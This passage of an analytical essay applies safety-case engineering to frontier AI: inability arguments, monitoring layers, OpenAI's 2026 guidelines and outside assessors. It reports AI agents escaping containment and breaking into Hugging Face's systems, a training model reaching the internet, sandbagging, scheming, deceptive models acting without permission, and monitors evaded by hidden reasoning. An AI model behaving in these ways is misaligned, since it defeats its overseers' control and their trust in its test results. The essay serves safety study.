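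This objection seems right for the overall number, but the calculations can still have a more modest use. *Enhancing Sensitivity Analysis in a Safety Case Argument* (Hobbs, Joyce and Lapenna, 2025) estimates confidence in the top claim to find which parts of the case most need better evidence. Suppose the hospital is 99 per cent sure of its computation claim, 97 per cent sure of the delivery claim and 90 per cent sure of the data claim. The product is 86 per cent. Raising confidence in the computation from 99 to 99.9 per cent would increase this only to 87 per cent, whereas raising confidence in the data from 90 to 95 per cent would increase it to 91. The hospital should therefore work on how staff enter the settings before it pays for a better proof. This advice would be the same if all three estimates were somewhat wrong.

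Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can capture confidence in a case. They ask separately whether the reasoning is valid, how strong the evidence is and which doubts remain. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* calls the "calculus of confidence" a research topic and expects that in many situations assessors will judge in words whether the remaining doubts are significant.

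### Doubts written by language models

Thinking of defeaters takes time and imagination, and several groups have tried using language models to do it, as in *CoDefeater* (2024). A model can easily produce a long list of doubts, but it is hard to tell how good they are. According to *Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026), two safety experts reviewed the output of one such system in 2024 and agreed little about its quality.

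Experts can often agree by chance. If two experts each approve 80 per cent of the defeaters at random, they will give the same verdict on 68 per cent (0.8² + 0.2²), so 70 per cent agreement would be barely above chance. The 2026 paper proposes a classifier that scores defeaters automatically, and evaluates it on safety cases for a car's adaptive cruise control and for the Large Hadron Collider. But the scores are hard to validate when experts disagree about which defeaters matter.

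Reviewing a whole case automatically is newer still. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) reports that no earlier work on language models and safety cases had attempted it. Models may be more useful for comparing a case with operating records. At the Nimrod's base, such a comparison could have set 30 leaks a year against a claim of one in a million flying hours. A model that only drafts more text would produce more of the kind of documents that QinetiQ's staff did not read.

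## Safety cases for frontier AI models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model about as capable as the best of its time. Its central component is a neural network that nobody can formally verify, and nobody has a complete specification of what it should do. In the radiotherapy case, the computation claim could at least be written as a formula. A developer arguing that a chatbot or a programming agent is safe therefore has to rely on tests, limits and checks.

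*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. The paper uses "safe enough" to mean the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so the top claim of a safety case has the same form as in other industries. The paper counts training as part of development, which matters because a model that can operate computers might do harm before release.

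### Four kinds of argument

In 2024 Joshua Clymer and colleagues sorted the arguments available to a developer into four kinds:

- *Inability*: the model cannot cause the stated harm in any realistic setting.
- *Control*: the model might be able to cause the harm, but measures around it would prevent this.
- *Trustworthiness*: the model could cause the harm, but it behaves as its developers intend.
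- *Deference*: other AI systems, whose judgment there is good reason to trust, conclude that the model is safe.

They expected developers to move down this list as models became more capable. A control argument resembles the case for the radiation detector, since it allows for bad outputs and limits the harm they can do. A trustworthiness argument needs evidence of how the model behaves in untested situations. A deference argument also has to address the risk that the advising systems make the same mistakes as the model they judge.

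*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts claims, arguments and evidence into finer categories. Formal methods are only one of its seven families of evidence, which also include operating data and expert judgment. It also offers templates for problems that older safety cases rarely faced, such as grading answers when nobody knows the right one, or keeping a case valid while the model changes.

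### An inability argument, step by step

The inability argument is the easiest of the four to work through. Arthur Goemans and colleagues published a template for it in 2024, using cyberattacks as the example harm. The template starts with a description of who might attack what, moves to tests that stand in for the attack, and ends with a conclusion about the risk.

Suppose a developer wants to claim that its model cannot enable an untrained criminal to shut down a hospital's computers for a week. Security experts work out what the criminal would have to do and pick out a step he could not manage alone, such as finding an unknown flaw in the hospital's software. Testers then design an easier task that needs the same skill, perhaps by using a smaller program and telling the model that there is a flaw to find. The model fails the task even with the best tools and instructions the testers can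 devise.

Let H mean that the criminal succeeds with the model's help, S that the model can do the difficult step, and T that it can pass the test. The argument is:

- If H, then S.
- If S, then T.
- Not T.
- Therefore not S, and therefore not H.

The reasoning is deductive, so all the doubt lies in the premises. The first premise is false if the criminal can avoid the difficult step by buying a stolen password. The second is false if the test is harder than the real task in some way, and the third is false if the model would have passed with better instructions.

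The third premise is also statistical. If the model fails 300 times out of 300, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that its success rate is below 1 per cent. But an attacker can try more than once. At a success rate of 0.5 per cent, which the tests do not rule out, 500 attempts would give a 92 per cent chance of at least one success. To keep that chance below 5 per cent, the success rate would have to be below about one in 10,000, and showing this would take 30,000 test runs without a success. The description of the threat therefore has to include how many attempts the attacker can make.

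The developer also needs a margin, because tools and instructions improve after the tests, and a result without one could be out of date by the time someone has reviewed it. Suppose the difficult step would take experts 32 hours, while the model can only handle tasks that take them two. The gap is a factor of 16, or four doublings. If new tools for the same model account for one doubling, and new models add another every four months, the developer has about a year before it has to find another argument.

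### When the model passes the test

At least one developer no longer has a margin between its models' cyberattack capabilities and its own risk threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level.

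OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels. A model at the "High" level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at the "Critical" level could create new ways of causing severe harm, and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards while developing it.

Passing the test doesn't show that a model would cause the harm, since the criminal might still fail at some other step. But without the premise "not T", the developer can't conclude anything from the argument, so it has to show that its safeguards work.

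Failed tests are also harder to interpret when models are more capable, because a model might recognise that it is being tested and underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Say testers initially think a model is equally likely to have a skill or lack it. If a skilled model always passes, one failure shows that the model lacks the skill. But if a skilled model has a one in five chance of failing deliberately, a model that fails still has a one in six chance (0.1 ÷ 0.6) of having the skill. Repeating the test doesn't help if a sandbagging model fails every time.

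### OpenAI's guidelines for training

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines published on 28 September 2026, says developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards good results. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says they are difficult to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

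The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines do not cover deployment, inside or outside the company. Many of them are meant to keep training from rewarding bad behaviour. People and AI agents should check the training tasks for flaws, and graders should penalise a model that exploits one. Automated graders should not see the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, because a model graded on its reasoning might learn to hide its intentions from monitors. OpenAI also wants developers to measure how often models recognise a test, with limits above which a run may not go ahead.

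Other guidelines concern people. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, lists several, including written dissents before a run, an account of the remaining risks, and approval by the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The dissents serve as defeaters, provided someone has to answer them.

Mowshowitz thinks carrying out the whole list would be far better than current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He distrusts relying on lists of risks. He would also like the board and ordinary technical staff to have a say, and wants any attempt at misbehaviour to count as an incident, even if a safeguard stopped it. The Therac-20 is evidence for this last point, because its interlocks hid a software error.

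By November the company had built part of this into its systems. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that every research job that runs a model as an agent must now be linked to an approved safety case.

### Four layers of protection

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, groups the company's safeguards into four layers. They do different jobs in a safety argument:

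| Layer | What it does | A reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment, or training the model to act as intended | Makes errors less likely | The model behaves differently when it recognises a test |
| Sandboxing, or restricting what the model can reach | Limits harm | The restrictions have a gap |
| Blocking safeguards, which stop particular actions | Limits harm | A harmful action is not on the list |
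| Monitoring of the model's reasoning and actions | Checks independently, and limits harm if it leads to a stop in time | The reasoning does not reveal what the model is doing |

Monitoring is only partly independent of the model being monitored. The radiation detector measures the dose directly, but a monitor that reads a model's reasoning gets its evidence from the model it is checking. For example, OpenAI notes that a model is easier to monitor if it states its intention to cheat than if it leaves that intention out. A monitor that checks actions is less exposed to this problem, but it may detect an action too late.

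How much the argument relies on each layer changes over three stages. During research, when the company knows least about a model's alignment, it relies mainly on sandboxing and monitoring. In the second stage, its employees use the model for practical work, and in the third, outsiders do. As the model gets access to more, the argument has to rely more on alignment and blocking safeguards. In Clymer's terms, the company moves from control towards trustworthiness, for which the evidence is weaker, as the possible harm grows.

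A safety review has to approve each move to the next stage. In September the company stopped at this point and cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which in tests was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission.

OpenAI describes the four layers as defence in depth, so that if one fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. But a model that can escape the sandbox may also be good at avoiding detection. If the sandbox fails to contain one harmful attempt in 100, and the monitor misses one in 100 of all harmful attempts but half of those that escape, then one attempt in 200 escapes undetected. That is 50 times the rate of one in 10,000 found by multiplying the two overall failure rates.

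Stopping a model also takes time. OpenAI's control system can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it, not counting the time needed to notice the problem. Unlike the radiation beam, an AI agent has no known limit on how fast it can do harm, so nobody can calculate the most harm it could do during the delay.

### Isolation that did not hold

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got out of their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An argument that such a test is safe might run as follows:

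1. The agents cannot reach any computer outside the test environment.
2. Agents cannot damage a computer that they cannot reach.
3. Therefore the test cannot damage anyone else's computers.

The reasoning is valid, but the first premise was false, so the claim of safety counts as unsupported under the rule in Assurance 2.0. So do the claims of safety in any other safety cases that relied on the same kind of isolation, including those for runs in which nothing had gone wrong.

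The incident also changes what counts as evidence for isolation. Thousands of successful trials are good evidence that a radiation detector will work tomorrow, because the beam does not search for weak points in the detector. An AI agent may try many ways round a restriction, and a more capable one will try ways that earlier models never found. A long record of contained runs with older models is therefore weak evidence about the next one, as Ariane 4's flights were for Ariane 5. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models attack its containment continuously. This tests the containment much more realistically than ordinary use does, although the model being trained may become stronger than the ones that did the testing.

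A further difficulty for inability arguments is that testers have to run a model to find out whether it can break into computers, so they need a safe place to run it before they know the answer. Like the argument for a consequence bound, the safety case for the test has to start by assuming that the model may do anything it is able to do. It cannot assume that the model will fail the test, because the developer does not yet know what the model is able to do.

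After July, OpenAI rebuilt its containment and cut frontier training off from the live internet. On 20 September, about ten weeks after the first failure, a model in training found a gap in the network restrictions and gained limited internet access, so the premise that containment would hold was false again. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

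By Littlewood and Rushby's standard, engineers can't keep claiming that a channel is perfect once it has failed. The developer can still make the more modest claim that escapes are rare, will be noticed quickly, and can do little damage in the meantime. The September incident is some evidence that escapes will be noticed quickly, since the company did notice and stop, but it is evidence against the claim that they are rare. OpenAI concluded from the Hugging Face incident that it should not rely on sandboxing alone, and it now monitors its frontier models in most settings.

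### Criticism from safety engineers

Several people who work on conventional safety cases think AI developers use the term without following enough of the method. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, point out that Clymer's group and *Safety cases for frontier AI* both justify safety cases for AI by citing their use in industries such as nuclear power. If developers leave out the techniques those industries use, that justification no longer applies.

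Their main complaint is that safety cases for AI start too late. In most of the AI work they surveyed, the developer finishes a model, looks for dangerous behaviour, finds none and argues that the model is safe to release. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions from the first design onwards, not because it passed its tests. A safety case should therefore begin with the earliest decisions about training and continue until the model is withdrawn. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, it would cover the choice of training data and the later training to refuse requests, and record the remaining risk and who accepted it.

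They also criticize details. In one argument about cyberattacks, a claim that the system poses no risk of a new kind of attack rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. In the hospital example, that would mean leaving out the steps from H to S and from S to T and citing only the failed tests. A reader could not see that a stolen password breaks the argument.

Clymer's group concentrated on catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Feakins and colleagues also question this definition of harm. They ask when a badly specified goal counts as a hazard under it, since the same flaw might cause small harms in many places and a large one somewhere else. An ordinary hazard analysis would record the flaw at once and assess its consequences afterwards.

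Feakins and colleagues' objection to "risk cases" seems weaker than their others. Clymer's group suggested that reviewers read a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the safety case. Feakins and colleagues reply that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases and that the Ministry of Defence rejected them. This is true of Haddon-Cave's proposal, which would have renamed the safety case, but Clymer's group proposed a second document, much like Bloomfield and Rushby's countercase.

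The treatment of extreme risks also needs more work. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a catastrophe is infinitely bad, even a tiny probability of it makes the product of likelihood and severity infinite. They suggest that the ALARP test eases the problem, but if the harm is infinite, so is the value of making it slightly less likely, and no finite cost is grossly disproportionate. To use ALARP here, someone would have to put a finite value on the harm or set a probability below which the risk is tolerable.

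Some AI safety researchers dislike safety cases for other reasons. Ryan Greenblatt has argued that they harm people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development, so his criticism applies to safety cases treated as paperwork.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* comes closest to replying for the AI researchers. It argues that classical methods fail to capture how AI systems change, so applying them more faithfully would not be enough. Both sides may be right. Hazard logs, named risk owners and arguments that connect claims to evidence would work for any technology, but nobody in the older industries has had to assess a component that might behave well only during tests.

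OpenAI's September guidelines address part of the criticism, whether or not the company intended them to. They begin with training, record dissent and require investigations of incidents. But they treat training and deployment separately, and Feakins and colleagues warn that dividing a model's life into separate cases hides how one stage affects the next.

### Compared with a nuclear power station

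In Britain, independent assessors and then ONR's inspectors review a nuclear operator's safety case. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group made up of the company's own safety leaders does most of the reviewing. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees it.

ONR can refuse a nuclear plant permission to operate. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* lets the company's leadership approve or reject the advisory group's recommendations, so the people who want to release a model can overrule those who advise against it. Unlike a nuclear operator, OpenAI could also adjust its requirements under the 2025 version if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, provided it said so publicly and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

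Courts could also refuse, though usually only after something has gone wrong. In November, California sued OpenAI, citing the Hugging Face incident and dozens of others. According to Mowshowitz, Florida's attorney general had already asked a court to halt ChatGPT's development until third parties approve its safeguards.

Sizewell B's computer-based protection system had to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands, and engineers could define exactly what counted as a demand. OpenAI's framework instead requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, so reviewers must judge how low the risk has to be.

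OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research reported that a training method reduced scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' intentions, from over 10 per cent of test cases to under 1 per cent. Even a rate of 0.5 per cent would mean 5,000 cases in a million comparable situations. The tests were designed to provoke the behaviour, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Estimating that rate requires knowing how often ordinary use produces similar situations, so the result cannot yet serve as a failure probability.

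### Assessors inside the company

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes their tasks. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will investigate whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

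Apollo's part looks most like the review of a safety case. Its team of six has four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not reward models for subverting safeguards.
2. Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
3. Models have not attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind an attempt.

The third claim depends heavily on the fourth. If monitors have found no attempts in a million sessions, and would have detected every one, the rate is below about three per million with 95 per cent confidence. If they would have detected only one attempt in ten, the same record shows only that the rate is below about 30 per million. If a model can hide its reasoning completely, the record provides almost no evidence about the rate.

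Under the terms of publication, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may say how the removals affect what readers can conclude. Apollo's role is much better than QinetiQ's was in the Nimrod safety case, provided that the assessors get to see what they ask for.

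In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but says the agreements fall short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. Altman had pledged to match Anthropic's offer to embed evaluators with employee-level access. The November agreements instead give each assessor what its task needs. They also let assessors publish criticism, which is not the same as ONR's power to withhold permission.

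### Shared standards and legal duties

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to set up a joint standards body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. Such a body could be useful because Feakins and colleagues call the lack of agreed requirements one of the biggest obstacles to AI safety cases. In Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI says standards could provide "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". The companies would still have to decide whether outsiders may judge that evidence inadequate.

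On 30 November OpenAI proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before building more powerful systems. The first threshold would concern whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

OpenAI suggests using *perplexity*, together with other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower values are better. A model that gave every actual next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Perplexity doesn't measure safety, so it could only determine when a safety case is due.

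It may not do even that very well. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws on TechCrunch, OpenAI's chief scientist accepts that values are hard to compare between companies and do not capture the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without crossing the threshold. Outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI has published, and the proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

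Existing law mainly requires developers to explain their methods, and does less to require that anyone accept their conclusions. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company assesses severe risks under California's frontier AI act and the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models the company has deployed externally and, in some cases, to internal use. Both of the 2026 escapes happened earlier, during testing and training.

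New proposals from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would require testing and audits and place government or government-licensed evaluators inside AI companies. Business Standard's *Cyber experts question Anthropic CEO Amodei's proposals for AI regulation* reports that he modelled them on bank supervision. One security executive objects that his plan to slow development at certain levels of capability cannot work until someone can measure those levels.

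*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American proposal, first proposes that government agencies publish a scale of AI hazards within six months, modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The agencies would also specify the safeguards for each level, and independent examiners inside the companies would then check that these are in place. The agencies would test the scale against real incidents, and there have been a fair number of those in 2026.
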